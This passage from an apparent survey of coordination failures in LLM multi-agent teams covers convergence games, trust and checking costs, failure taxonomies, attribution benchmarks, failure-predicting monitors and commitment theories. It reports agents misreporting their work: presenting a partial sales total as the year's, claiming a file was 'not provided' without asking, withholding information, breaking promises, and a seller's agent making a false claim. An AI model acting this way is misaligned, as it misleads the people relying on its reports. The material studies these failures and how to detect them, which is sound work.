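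In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied much larger groups playing a simple game. In each round, two agents each picked one of two words, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five rounds. The researchers measured how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate groups too large to run directly.

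One test used GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African". A single agent had no preference between them, but groups tended to settle on "African":

| Agents in the group | Chance of settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | about 100% |

Groups sometimes reversed their members' individual preference. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

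Neither word was correct, and the agents earned points for matching, so the game can't show that large groups believe false claims more readily. All the agents in a group also ran on the same model. The result does undermine the argument that a large team can be trusted because its answers are consistent. A developer who ran 1,000 agents ten times would almost certainly get the same word every time, but because of how the agents respond to one another, not because of any evidence for that word.

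### When trusting a partner is efficient

An agent that checked every claim would get little done, so there is a good case for trust. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures trust in a game where four agents must find a four-part password. Each agent knows one part. It can spend one of its four coins to work out another part for itself, or rely on its partners and submit a password. A wrong password kills the agent that submits it. If nobody submits one, a random agent dies.

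One partner was a script whose reliability Chen controlled. When it was always right, four of the six models learned to check much less with memory of earlier games than without it. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3, and GPT-5.1 from 2.8 to 0.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed, from 6.2 to 5.7, and scored worst in every version of the game. In versions where the partner sometimes failed, only 44% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's agents survived, compared with 84% of GPT-5.1's. Of Gemini 2.5 Flash's deaths, 99% occurred because nobody had submitted a password.

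Agents became suspicious again after a failure, though not always in proportion to the evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents aimed 57% of their later checks at the unreliable partner after two failures in a row, but only 24% when the two failures were spread apart. GPT-5.1 concentrated its checks on the partner that had failed, but the two Claude models tended to recheck the whole team after a single failure.

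The game is designed to make hesitation deadly, the puzzles are simple arithmetic, and each condition had only five to ten runs. Still, the results show that models will check a partner when checking is a listed option and they know what they give up by choosing it. The agents in Shekkizhar and colleagues' scenarios were not given such an option, which may partly explain why they never went back to a source.

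The ask-or-act rule extends to checking a claim. Let *q* be the probability that the claim is wrong, *d* the probability that a check would reveal the error, *L* the loss from relying on a wrong claim, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking pays when

*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, and a check takes 3 minutes and catches 90% of errors. If one agent would waste an hour on a false claim, the check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.90 × 60, or about 1.1 minutes, which is less time than it takes. If five agents would each waste an hour, a single check saves 5.4 minutes and is worth making. If each of the five checked separately, they would spend 15 minutes to save the same 5.4, so it is better to check the claim once, before it spreads.

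A good record lowers *q*. If an agent starts with no idea how reliable its partner is and then finds *n* claims correct and none wrong, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate, puts the chance that the next claim is wrong at 1/(*n* + 2). Checking stops being worth the time after 16 correct claims if one hour is at stake, and after 88 if five hours are. Only claims that the agent has tested, or whose results it has seen, count towards the record. The record is also weak evidence about claims that a partner has a special reason to misstate. A merchant's agent may be truthful about prices and sizes for months and still misreport its stock.

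The value of *d* depends on what information the check uses. Becker and colleagues added an agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote, but it never improved accuracy. That agent read only the debate, and the others had already stated their answers by then. A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points under voting when all three agents had read the false passage, and did not significantly lower it when the passage was true. In the escrow case, the seller's agent would probably have repeated its assurance if asked whether it was sure. Asking it for the ZIP code would have given the platform's agent something to compare with the order.

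## Finding a mismatch that nobody has mentioned

In the escrow case, one question about the ZIP code would have exposed the false claim, but often nobody knows which question to ask. According to a study that Abbaschian cites, people in conversation start a repair about once every 1.4 minutes, so many of their misunderstandings surface as they talk. When agents don't start repairs, a developer has to look for the mismatch in the team's output, usually a result and a long transcript.

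A team's result alone reveals little about mismatches. Suppose the result is right only if three unchecked assumptions are all true, and each has an independent 90% chance of being true. The team succeeds in 0.9³, or 73%, of runs, and an outcome score gives those runs full marks. In the other 27%, the score shows that something went wrong but not what. Each assumption is false in 0.10/0.271, or 37%, of the failed runs, so a developer who picks one to fix will usually pick one that was true. An outcome score also covers only what its designer thought to check, which is how a settlement that leaked confidential findings passed all ten checks.

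A process measure would give all these runs the same score. A simple one is the share of important assumptions that an agent confirmed before acting on them, which is zero out of three in every run here. But someone has to list the important assumptions, and that is easy only in a test whose designer planted them. Counting questions takes less work, but an agent can then score higher by asking about things it already knows.

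### Reading transcripts against a list of failures

The best-known list of such failures is MAST, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Six experts read 150 transcripts from five frameworks (software packages for running teams of agents) without setting categories in advance. The transcripts averaged over 15,000 lines, and each expert spent more than 20 hours on them. Three annotators then labelled small batches, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the definitions. Their agreement eventually reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

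An early version of the paper covered about 200 tasks. The final version covers 1,642 transcripts from seven frameworks, all labelled by OpenAI's o1 model. The 0.88 figure comes from people labelling about 15 transcripts, so it doesn't measure how reliable the labels are across the full set.

MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the work. The misalignment group has six modes:

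| Failure mode | Share of recorded failures |
|---|---|
| Acting in a way that doesn't match the stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| Proceeding on a wrong assumption instead of asking | 6.8% |
| Restarting the conversation unexpectedly | 2.2% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Withholding important information | 0.85% |

The shares of all 14 modes add up to 100%, so they must be shares of recorded failures, not of runs. A judge can label a failure as withholding only if the transcript reveals that the agent had the information, so the low figure for withholding doesn't show that agents nearly always share what they know. In one example, a Phone Agent didn't tell a Supervisor Agent what format a username needed, the Supervisor didn't ask, and the logins kept failing. Cemri and colleagues point out that missing information can also mean that an agent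 ignored a message or lost part of its context.

The models in this collection, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, and the mix of failures varied greatly between frameworks. Still, the taxonomy helped to find fixes. ChatDev, a simulated software company, had produced a chess program that compiled but didn't follow the rules of chess. Adding a check against the task's overall aim raised ChatDev's success rate by 15.6 points with the same model.

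Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) later worked with IBM Research to apply MAST to agents that handle IT incidents, because a success rate alone didn't explain why the agents failed. But MAST is a fixed list, so it can't cover faults that depend on one system's roles or subject. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) uses models to write a separate list for each system from its transcripts. Lists for six subjects shared only 14% of their entries on average. On one set of expert-labelled transcripts, labels based on a list made this way agreed with the experts' labels better than those based on a hand-made list (0.68 against 0.52 on the same scale).

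The practical gain over MAST was smaller. A coding agent that reviewed its own work against the new list solved 70% of its tasks, compared with 68% using MAST and 60% using free-form criticism. Most of the improvement over free-form criticism seems to have come from having a list at all.

### Naming the agent and the step

A developer needs to know where to make the repair, which a label such as "withheld information" doesn't specify. Failure attribution is the task of identifying the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. In the flight example, the responsible agent is the orchestrator, and the decisive step is the handoff in which it left out the 6 PM limit.

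The standard test, Who&When, has 184 failed runs with human labels. The first methods identified the exact step where the run went wrong in 25.5% of cases on one part of the test and 8.8% on the other. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) improved on this by having a model map which steps used information from which earlier ones. In one run, an agent retrieved a film ranking at step 12, a second agent missed *Demon Slayer* in the ranking at step 16, and the team reported five films instead of six at step 19. DeFA used the map to trace the wrong count back to step 16.

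The researchers also used Who&When Pro, a newer and larger benchmark. They tested each method with three recent models, which gives these ranges:

| What the method got right | Who&When, single prompt | Who&When, DeFA | Pro, single prompt | Pro, DeFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 62–63% | 69–72% | 67–72% | 75–85% |
| Exact step | 15–18% | 49–53% | 68–72% | 76–80% |
| Within three steps | 61–73% | 69–72% | 89–92% | 93–95% |

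On the original test, the best method still misses the exact step about half the time. The simple prompt gets within three steps of it nearly as often as DeFA does, so a developer who plans to read the surrounding steps anyway gains less from DeFA.

Scores on Pro are probably higher largely because of how its makers produced the failures. *ReCast* (2026) explains that they inserted one error into a successful run and kept the case only if the result changed from right to wrong. This gives good grounds for the label, but a planted error may stand out more than a natural one. The Pro sample that Deng and colleagues used also includes single-agent runs, which *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out because methods have nearly solved them.

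A fixed rule that ignores the transcript's content can even score highly. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied customer-service agents that mostly failed by giving up, in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. On three sets of these runs, always naming the last step was correct 67–96% of the time, because that step was usually the one labeled as the cause. When the researchers replayed 596 failures, they could confirm a step that had put the goal out of reach in only 66 of them. Who&When is less affected by this problem. The best fixed rules score 16% and 12% on its two parts, while the best published methods score 52% and 28%.

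A silent mismatch may have no single decisive step. In the time-zone case, the meeting would have gone ahead as planned if A had named its time zone or B had asked. Under the definition, A is at fault because its message came first, although the message was ordinary. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes newer work that allows several defensible answers for one failure.

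The log must also include each agent's input. The orchestrator's outputs would show a clear request for the cheapest flight, and only its input would show that the request left out a limit. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites a benchmark on which such full records improved attribution by up to 76.5%.

### Asking each agent separately

A developer may miss an assumption that an agent never put into words, even with a full log. The developer can instead pause the run and ask each agent separately what its goal is, what it is assuming and what it expects its partner to do next.

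Suppose agent A prepares a price list and agent B puts it on a shop's website. The list gives prices before a 20% sales tax, and the website displays whatever prices B enters as the final price. The agents' only messages so far are "Price list ready" and "Thanks, I'll take it from here". The developer gets these answers:

| Question | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| What is the goal? | Get the new prices onto the website | Get the new prices onto the website |
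| Do the listed prices include tax? | No | Yes |
| What will B do next? | Send the list to the sales manager | Publish the list |

A and B have the same goal but different assumptions about tax. B will charge $100 for an item that should cost $120, and the shop will keep only $83.33 after tax. A is also relying on a review that B doesn't plan to request.

The developer should question copies of the agents, so that the answers don't enter the run and change it. Neither copy should see the other's answers, because models often converge when they do. Even matching answers can be wrong. If A and B both thought the list included tax, they would agree and the shop would still lose money, so the developer also has to check their answers against the source of the prices. Someone also has to suspect a problem with tax to ask about it. If the developer asks only "What are you assuming?", the agents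 may never mention tax.

An agent's stated beliefs may also have little to do with how it acts. B's "Yes" is a new output, prompted by a question that mentions tax. If nobody had asked, B might have copied the numbers across without tax affecting its choice. Researchers distinguish literal theory of mind (correctly describing what a partner believes or knows) from functional theory of mind (acting on it). *ToMAS* (Ishfaq and Melo, 2026) cites a study in which leading models could report a partner's beliefs but scored 0% on hard tasks that required using them.

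The developer can test whether B's belief matters by telling a copy of B that the prices exclude tax and letting it continue. If the copy publishes $120, correcting the belief is enough. If it still publishes $100, the developer needs to change B's instructions or the publishing tool.

Ishfaq and Melo tried to turn real failures into questions about what a partner knew or needed. They started with transcripts with a misalignment label from MAST. They kept a transcript only if one agent had failed to account for another's role, knowledge or intentions, and if the record supported a clear question and a better action. In one resulting item, a model must recognise that an agent handling Spotify needs an access token, not an account password.

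Only 39 of the 242 transcripts they examined qualified, and 28 of those came from one framework running on GPT-4o. They had already excluded another 258, in which an assistant worked with a partner that only ran code. Much of what MAST calls misalignment may therefore have little to do with wrong beliefs about a partner. This weakens Cemri and colleagues' case that such failures call for deeper "social reasoning".

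ToMAS is a pilot and doesn't yet show that practising on such questions helps. Ishfaq and Melo trained a small model on the 39 items, but the training changed the model too little to affect its answers, and it passed the same 2 of 28 test questions before and after.

### Warning during a run

All these methods work on a finished or paused run. Pitre and colleagues also built monitors that try to predict a failure one round before it starts. The monitors covered three failures from the researchers' debates: premature consensus, disagreements that the agents never settle on the merits, and failure to recover after an agent has answered "unknown".

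The monitors use the agents' answers and stated confidence, not their messages. After each round, software converts these into 40 numbers, such as the size of the majority and how many agents have just changed their answers. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, then estimates whether the failure will begin in the next round. The data came from 304 debates, with one that ended correctly and one that ended wrongly for each of 152 questions. For each test, the researchers held out both debates on one question and trained on the rest.

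| Failure | Debates with the failure | Warnings that were right | Failures caught in time | Debates judged correctly | Same, if the monitor never warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | 134 of 304 | 60% | 69% | 66% | 56% |
| Unsettled disagreement | 136 of 303 | 52% | 70% | 58% | 55% |
| No recovery after "unknown" | 92 of 299 | 88% | 74% | 89% | 69% |

The monitor for unsettled disagreements is barely better than no monitor. The monitor for "unknown" answers does well, but its task is easier because an agent must answer "unknown" before the failure can occur. A rule that warned whenever an agent answered "unknown" caught 92% of the failures, and 74% of its warnings were right. GPT-4.1-mini, which did read the messages, correctly classified only 53% of debates for premature consensus.

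False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where failures are presumably rarer than in this sample. The published figures imply that the premature-consensus monitor gives a false alarm in about 36% of debates without the failure. If 100 of 1,000 debates had the failure, the monitor would catch 69 of them and raise about 325 false alarms, so only about one warning in six would be right. Naagarajan and Streif found the same problem with a monitor that reads a model's internal activations. A quarter of its alerts were right when 5% of runs failed, but only 6% were right when 1% failed. They recommend using such a monitor to decide which runs a person should review first.

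The earliest warning comes after the first round, so these monitors can't predict the effect of an assumption that every agent brought to the debate. Pitre and colleagues also didn't act on any of the warnings, so their results show how well the monitors predict failures, but not whether a warning would help a team reach the right answer.

### Testing whether agents report obstacles

A tester who creates a problem on purpose knows what an agent should mention. For example, the tester can delete one of four quarterly sales files, ask for an annual total, and check whether the agent reports that a quarter is missing. If the agent adds up three quarters and presents the sum as the year's sales, it has made an ungrounded assumption without disclosing it, and the total still looks plausible.

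If the agent doesn't report the gap, the tester can repeat the run with an added instruction to report anything that blocked the work. If the agent then mentions the missing quarter, it could probably have done so the first time but doesn't by default. If it still doesn't mention the quarter, it may not have noticed that a file was missing. Model outputs vary from run to run, so the tester should run both versions several times.

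Such a test works only for obstacles that the agent runs into. The search agent that never received the 6 PM limit had nothing to report. A mention can also be misleading, as when a lead agent wrote that a file was "not provided" although it had never asked for the file. A stricter test would check the log to see whether the agent had looked for the file or asked a partner.

### People and models as judges

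Nearly all these methods need a judge to read transcripts, and models now do most of that work. How well they do it depends on the question:

| Judgement | Agreement between people | Model compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Which MAST failures a transcript contains | 0.88 (kappa) | 0.77 (kappa) |
| Which detailed failures a debate contains, in Pitre and colleagues' study | 0.73 (overlap of labels) | 0.84 (F1) |
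| Whether a failure suits ToMAS | 0.92 (kappa) | Not tested |
| Which exact step was decisive, in Who&When | No comparable figure | 49–53% correct, using DeFA |

Kappa is (*p* − *e*)/(1 − *e*), where *p* is how often two judges agree and *e* is how often they would agree by chance. The o1 judge for MAST agreed with people on 94% of labels. Most transcripts lack most of the 14 failures, so chance alone would produce about 74% agreement, which gives a kappa of 0.77. Without worked examples in o1's prompt, its kappa was only 0.58, about the same as that of the judge in the negotiation study.

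The second row mixes two scales. For a single pair of label sets, an overlap of 0.73 corresponds to an F1 of about 0.84, so the model seems to have matched the settled human labels about as closely as the annotators matched one another.

The human figures also look somewhat better than they should. The MAST annotators spent about 10 hours resolving disagreements before they reached 0.88, so newcomers would probably agree less. For the ToMAS figure, an author and a supervisor labelled 18 transcripts, eight of which came from the easily recognised group in which the partner only ran code.

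Models do worse when the transcript doesn't show whether the run succeeded. In the customer-service runs, success depended on the final state of a database, and the conversation could end politely even when the run had failed. A Mistral model that read these transcripts classified 99% of them as failures, and its stated probabilities ranked the runs no better than chance. Timing is also hard to judge. When Pitre and colleagues had a model label premature consensus twice, with nearly identical definitions, the two sets of labels agreed with a kappa of only 0.62. When both sets marked a failure, they placed its start in the same round 81% of the time. The monitors learned from labels like these, so some of their apparent errors may be labeling errors.

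## What a shared commitment is and how to record it

Judges find broken agreements hard to label partly because agents rarely write down what they have agreed to. Decades before language models, researchers studied what it takes for one agent to make a promise that another accepts and may rely on, and what the promise obliges them to tell each other. Their theories differ mainly over whether a commitment is a state of the agents' minds or a public fact about them.

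### The duty to tell a partner

*Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) contrasts a convoy with ordinary traffic, where drivers coordinate through signs and rules but aren't doing anything together. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) shows that a convoy needs more than good intentions. Suppose driver A leads and driver B follows until B knows the way home, and each intends to do their part as long as the other does. If A realises that they don't know where B lives, nothing stops A from speeding away. Even if both drivers are considerate, B may pull over with engine trouble, and A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on. B may be afraid to pull over for this reason.

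Levesque and colleagues' solution is the joint persistent goal. Let *p* be the goal and *q* the reason for having it. MB stands for mutual belief, ◇*p* means that *p* will be true at some point, and □¬*p* means that it never will be. Agents *x* and *y* have a joint persistent goal if:

1. they mutually believe that *p* is not yet true: MB(¬*p*);
2. they mutually believe that both want it: MB(GOAL(*x*, ◇*p*) ∧ GOAL(*y*, ◇*p*));
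3. until they mutually believe that *p* is true, that it is impossible, or that *q* no longer holds, they mutually believe that each has *p* as a "weak goal": UNTIL [MB(*p*) ∨ MB(□¬*p*) ∨ MB(¬*q*)] MB(WG(*x*, *p*) ∧ WG(*y*, *p*)).

What an agent with a weak goal must want depends on what it believes:

| What the agent believes | What it must want |
|---|---|
| *p* is still open | *p* to become true |
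| *p* is true | Mutual belief that *p* is true |
| *p* is impossible | Mutual belief that *p* is impossible |
| *q* no longer holds | Mutual belief that *q* no longer holds |

The last row comes from the version in *Teamwork*, which the computer scientist Peter Stone sets out in his lecture slides. In the 1990 paper, a joint goal could end when *q* lapsed, but an agent that privately discovered this had no duty to announce it.

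To see how the duty arises, suppose a search agent and a booking agent jointly aim to get the user a ticket for a flight that lands before 6 PM. The search agent learns that every such flight has sold out. In this theory an agent can't want what it believes impossible, so it drops the original goal. But the booking agent doesn't know about the sellout, so the two don't yet mutually believe that the goal is impossible, and the third condition still applies. That condition requires the search agent to have a weak goal, and the only row that fits is the one for an impossible *p*. The search agent must therefore try to make the impossibility mutually believed. The same reasoning applies if it learns that the user already has a ticket or has called off the trip.

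An agent that is free to stop work without telling its partner therefore never had a joint persistent goal. An agent that has one must also keep working when it only suspects that its partner has given up. Levesque and colleagues defend this requirement by arguing that the partner will eventually tell the agent if the work is futile, and that a team would dissolve if its members quit at the first doubt.

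The theory assumes that agents can always reach the mutual belief they need, but Halpern and Moses showed that they can't if messages may get lost. Levesque and colleagues offer a partial solution: write an expiry date into *q* so that the commitment can end whatever has happened to *p*.

The duty would not have saved the 2 PM meeting. Once both calendars had an entry, A and B each believed that they had reached their goal, and "Confirmed" reported that belief. Both would have done their duty, and the entries would still have been five hours apart. *Task-Oriented Dialogue as a Consequence of Joint Activity* derives requests for clarification from the speakers' joint intention to finish a task, but an agent only asks for clarification if it notices that something is unclear. The theory rules out silent abandonment but gives much less protection against ungrounded assumptions.

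Keeping a partner informed also takes effort. STEAM, a teamwork system that Milind Tambe presented in 1997, built on joint intentions but weighed the burden of communicating against the harm from miscoordination. This resembles the ask-or-act rule, except that the agent is unsure whether its partner already knows the news. If an uninformed partner would waste 20 minutes and a message takes 2, the agent should send the message unless it is at least 90% sure that the partner knows. But the belief that a partner already knows is the kind that agents fail to check.

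### Work that nobody has taken on yet

A joint persistent goal doesn't explain how partners divide the work. *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) addresses this with SharedPlans. In its main example, Kate and Dan agree to cook dinner. Kate will make an appetizer, Dan lasagna, and they will make the dessert together.

The theory depends on a distinction between intending *to* do something and intending *that* something be the case. Kate intends to make the appetizer, so she has to work out how, and she must believe she can. She also intends that Dan be able to make the lasagna. This intention doesn't commit her to any particular action, but it stops her from using the only lasagna pan for her appetizer. Her intention that they make dinner would not stop her on its own, because Dan could make spaghetti instead.

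Intending that a partner succeed also leads an agent to help. If Kate believes that Dan may not manage the main course and that she could remove the obstacle, for example by picking up his child, she must consider doing so. Dan, who is chopping onions anyway, may chop an extra one for Kate. One of the theory's rules is that an agent considers helping a partner if doing so reduces the agent's own overall effort in getting the group's work done.

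Partners don't have to tell each other everything. Dan must believe that some recipe will work for Kate and that she has a complete plan for using it, but he doesn't need to know the recipe. This suits agents with separate contexts, which can't share all they have read. But Dan can avoid conflicts only over the pans and ingredients he knows Kate will need.

Most plans start out incomplete, so Grosz and Kraus define a partial SharedPlan, in which the partners may have only part of a recipe or may not have decided who will do a job. Grosz and Kraus call an undecided job the "unreconciled case". For example, when nobody has agreed to buy the wine, Kate and Dan still have a partial SharedPlan if they mutually believe that one of them can buy it and that both are considering whether to commit to someone buying it. Each then has to weigh that commitment against their other commitments. Once Kate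 fully intends that someone buy the wine, she must consider buying it herself or persuading Dan to. Whoever takes the job must tell the other enough to show that they can do it and intend to.

A hired contractor is different from a partner. If Kate and Dan pay someone to refinish their floors, they intend that the contractor succeed, but the contractor need not care whether the rest of the renovation succeeds. An orchestrator's helper, which sees one assignment and returns one result, looks more like a contractor than a partner, as did the coders in the sepsis experiments.

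Those experiments also expose a gap in the theory. Telling every coder to take responsibility for the system's safety is close to asking each one to intend that the whole program be safe. This did not reliably help, but appointing one safety lead did. The theory's rules allow several agents to consider taking an unassigned job, but Grosz and Kraus leave designers to decide how the group chooses one of them. Telling agents to care about the result may also not produce the intention that the theory requires.

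### Promises that outsiders can check

SharedPlans and joint persistent goals both define a commitment by what agents believe and intend. Other accounts rest on obligations. *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity* lists the philosophers Raimo Tuomela and Margaret Gilbert among their proponents, along with Cristiano Castelfranchi, who argued for "social commitments" between agents. The computer scientist Munindar Singh developed social commitments into a notation that software can use. Singh (2008), in *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*, treats them as conditional by default:

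C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)

The debtor commits to the creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent holds. Suppose that in a shared coding project agent B promises agent A that, once A publishes the name of its new function, B will add a check that calls it. This is C(B, A, A publishes the name, B adds the check). Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, sets out who may change a commitment, and his later work adds the step called detaching:

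| Operation | Who performs it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The debtor | B makes the promise |
| Detach | Anyone who makes the antecedent true | A publishes the name, so B now owes the check |
| Discharge | Normally the debtor, by making the consequent true | B adds the check |
| Release | The creditor or the group | A tells B that it no longer needs the check |
| Delegate | The new debtor or the group | Agent D takes over the job from B |
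| Assign | The creditor or the group | A hands its claim to agent E, which now maintains the function |
| Cancel | The debtor, within the group's rules | B withdraws the promise |

Delegation matters most for handoffs. In *Service-Oriented Computing* (Singh, 2019), a debtor who delegates a commitment remains ultimately responsible for it. So if an orchestrator promises the user a flight before 6 PM and gives the job to a search agent, the orchestrator still owes the user that flight, even if the handoff left out part of the request.

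Singh argues that agents need to be able to withdraw from commitments because circumstances change, but that committing would be pointless if they could withdraw freely. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* gives a life cycle in which cancelling a promise terminates it if its condition has not been met, and violates it if it is already due. If B withdraws before A publishes the name, A has lost little, but after that A may already have written code that depends on the check.

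The notation covers both practical commitments, in which the debtor promises to bring something about, and dialectical commitments, in which it asserts that something is true. When the seller's agent in the escrow dispute said that the ZIP codes matched, it made a dialectical commitment. The claim was false, so the agent failed to meet that commitment, and nobody had to establish whether it was lying.

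Singh's main argument for commitments is that others can check them. In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh (1999) objects to defining messages by the sender's beliefs and intentions, because there is no uniform way to determine these when different people have built the agents. A commitment, by contrast, depends on public events. In *Commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh says an agent complies if, in every interaction, it has fulfilled all its promises that have fallen due by the end.

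He uses airlines to show that an agent can be committed to something without having it as a goal. An airline that sells 120 tickets for a 100-seat plane is committed to every passenger, but it can't have the goal of boarding them all. Commitment doesn't require mutual belief either. In another example, Bianca offers Alessia a camera, perhaps only to stop her from accepting someone else's offer, and Alessia suspects as much. They don't mutually believe that Bianca will deliver, yet Alessia can still complain if Bianca doesn't. If commitment required mutual belief, Alessia's doubt would have cancelled it.

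The argument works only for promises about things that someone else can see. Singh gives the example of a merchant who promises to supply the oldest cello string in stock, which the customer has no way to verify. The CooperBench agent whose partner failed to add a promised check could not verify the promise either. Promises also need deadlines, because otherwise B can answer every complaint by saying it will add the check later.

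Singh does not always require the creditor to agree to a commitment. Castelfranchi requires explicit acceptance, which Singh considers reasonable in some applications but not others. Acceptance seems worth requiring for agents working together, because if A never accepted B's promise to write a check, A may be writing the same check itself.

### From conversation to shared record

İnan and colleagues want agents to maintain an explicit shared record of their commitments, a design taken from older dialogue systems. In the "information state" approach of Larsson and Traum (2000), a system stores an agent's private beliefs and plans separately from what the participants have publicly committed to. Traum's earlier model of grounding (1994) specifies how acts such as repair and acknowledgement update the shared part.

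İnan and colleagues add a rule that an item enters shared memory only after one agent has presented it and its partners have accepted it. An agent's inference stays in its private memory, however confident the agent is. They contrast this with Generative Agents, a simulation in which each character stores its own experiences, and with a model's context window, which they consider too short-lived to support lasting commitments. The objection to the context window applies only to a model without a harness, since a harness can save a record to a file and put it back into the context.

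They also want agents to treat a clarifying question as an action to choose when it is more useful than proceeding. They suggest asking when uncertainty about a partner's intent passes a threshold, though by the ask-or-act rule that threshold should depend on the stakes. Audits would cover the history of grounding as well as the log of actions. If an agent books the wrong flight, an ordinary test covers whether it used the booking tool correctly. An audit of grounding would also cover whether it first checked what the user meant.

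### A record of the 2 PM meeting

The paper does not include a sample record, but its rule is easy to apply to the meeting between Boston and London. This constructed version starts from the same proposal:

| Move | What happens | Shared record afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposal | A proposes 2 PM on 12 January | Empty |
| 2. Check | B asks whether A means London time | Empty |
| 3. Repair | A explains that it means Boston time, which is 7 PM in London | Empty |
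| 4. Acknowledgement | B restates the time as 7 PM in London | The meaning of "2 PM" |
| 5. Offer | B finds that its principal is free. It offers to book the hour within a day of receiving a link to the call, and to tell A if its calendar entry later changes | No change |
| 6. Acceptance | A accepts, makes matching offers and sends the link | B's two commitments added |
| 7. Acceptance | B accepts A's offers, books the hour and sends A the calendar entry | A's two commitments added |
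| 8. Discharge | A checks B's entry, then books the hour and sends its own entry, which B checks | Both bookings marked as done |

After the fourth move the agents understand each other, but they have not agreed to meet. B's principal might have been at dinner at 7 PM. A system that treated B's acknowledgement as consent would have recorded a commitment that B never made. At the end, the record looks like this:

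| Debtor | Creditor | If | Then | Accepted at | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | (no condition) | "2 PM" means 2 PM in Boston | Move 4 | Claim stands |
| B | A | A sends the link | B books 7 PM London time within a day | Move 6 | Discharged |
| A | B | (no condition) | A books 2 PM Boston time within a day | Move 7 | Discharged |
| B | A | B's calendar entry changes | B tells A within an hour | Move 6 | Waiting |
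| A | B | A's calendar entry changes | A tells B within an hour | Move 7 | Waiting |

The last two rows turn the duty to tell from *On Acting Together* into promises that others can check. In the original theory, the duty begins when an agent comes to believe that the goal is out of reach, which nobody else can observe. The promises apply when a calendar entry changes, which leaves a record, but they cover fewer cases. For example, neither promise applies if the Londoner mentions to B that they will be on a plane that evening and B doesn't change the calendar.

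The record also depends heavily on how B responds. If B had simply accepted "2 PM", the entry would have counted as presented and accepted, and the false assumption would have been recorded as an agreement. One safeguard is to require the accepting agent to restate the item in its own terms. Another is to reject any time without a time zone. Fixed formats are generally brittle, but this rule makes sense because designers already know about the mistake it prevents. To catch the fifteen-minute meeting, the agents would also have to record its length and purpose.

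Eight moves is a lot for one meeting, but the next should take fewer because A and B can reuse the entry about Boston time. İnan and colleagues cite a study in which people describing pictures to each other used shorter descriptions as their shared history grew. Even a shorter exchange may not be worth the effort for a booking that either agent could fix in a minute.

It also matters who keeps the record. If each agent keeps a copy, a lost message can leave A relying on a promise that B has recorded as cancelled. If one agent keeps the only copy, it may record agreements that never happened, as the personal agents did when they stored ignored proposals as confirmed facts. Linking each entry to the messages in which agents proposed and accepted it lets anyone check that the agreement happened.

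### Do language models have the required intentions?

The mental theories require a lot of an agent. For Grosz and Kraus, an agent that intends to do something must believe it can, work out how, and avoid taking on conflicting intentions. Levesque and colleagues also assume that agents have consistent beliefs and know exactly what they themselves believe and want.

Language-model agents sometimes meet some of these conditions. They can plan, retry after a failure and refuse work that conflicts with their instructions. They have more difficulty persisting, because an intention lasts from one output to the next only if something in the agent's context carries it forward, and the harness may drop that part when it compacts the conversation. Even when a promise stays in context, an agent may break it, as the models in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* often did with promises stated in their prompts.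 Agents may also be unable to identify their own goals.

The theories are still useful despite this. Grosz and Kraus present theirs as a specification for building agents, not a description of minds, and a developer can test whether an agent behaves as it requires, for example by returning to the task after a setback, leaving the lasagna pan alone, and telling its partner when it gives up. An agent may pass one of these tests and fail another, so it seems better to ask which parts of an intention it has than whether it has intentions at all.

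With a public record, we can decide whether an agent has kept its word without knowing what went on inside the model. If B promised to add a check to the code by noon and the check isn't there, B has broken its promise. But a partner deciding whether to rely on B has to predict whether B will keep its promise, and B's inner workings matter to that prediction. If all 120 passengers turn up for the 100-seat flight, each has on average an 83% chance of a seat, although the airline has made them all the same promise. Singh accepts that an agent is more likely to keep a commitment if it also has the matching goal and is competent.

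Airlines compensate the passengers they leave behind, and Singh notes that a marketplace such as eBay can penalise a seller who doesn't deliver. Such sanctions may have little effect on an agent that starts every task with a fresh context. To be effective, they would have to apply to the organisation that runs the agent, or change what the agent's harness allows.

A record also covers only what the agents thought to promise. Kate could keep every listed commitment and still take the lasagna pan if the list didn't mention it. The CooperBench pairs that agreed on lines but not on design had the same problem. An agent's intention that its partner succeed is supposed to cover such gaps, so even a complete record of commitments would not replace it.

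İnan and colleagues did not test their proposal. The closest evidence is the improvement from Grounding Layer, which involved one agent and its user rather than two agents making promises to each other. In the CooperBench team experiments, the shared scratchpad mattered more than the formal system of requests and replies. This supports keeping a written record, but not necessarily the strict rule for what may enter it.

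## Software that checks and enforces agreements

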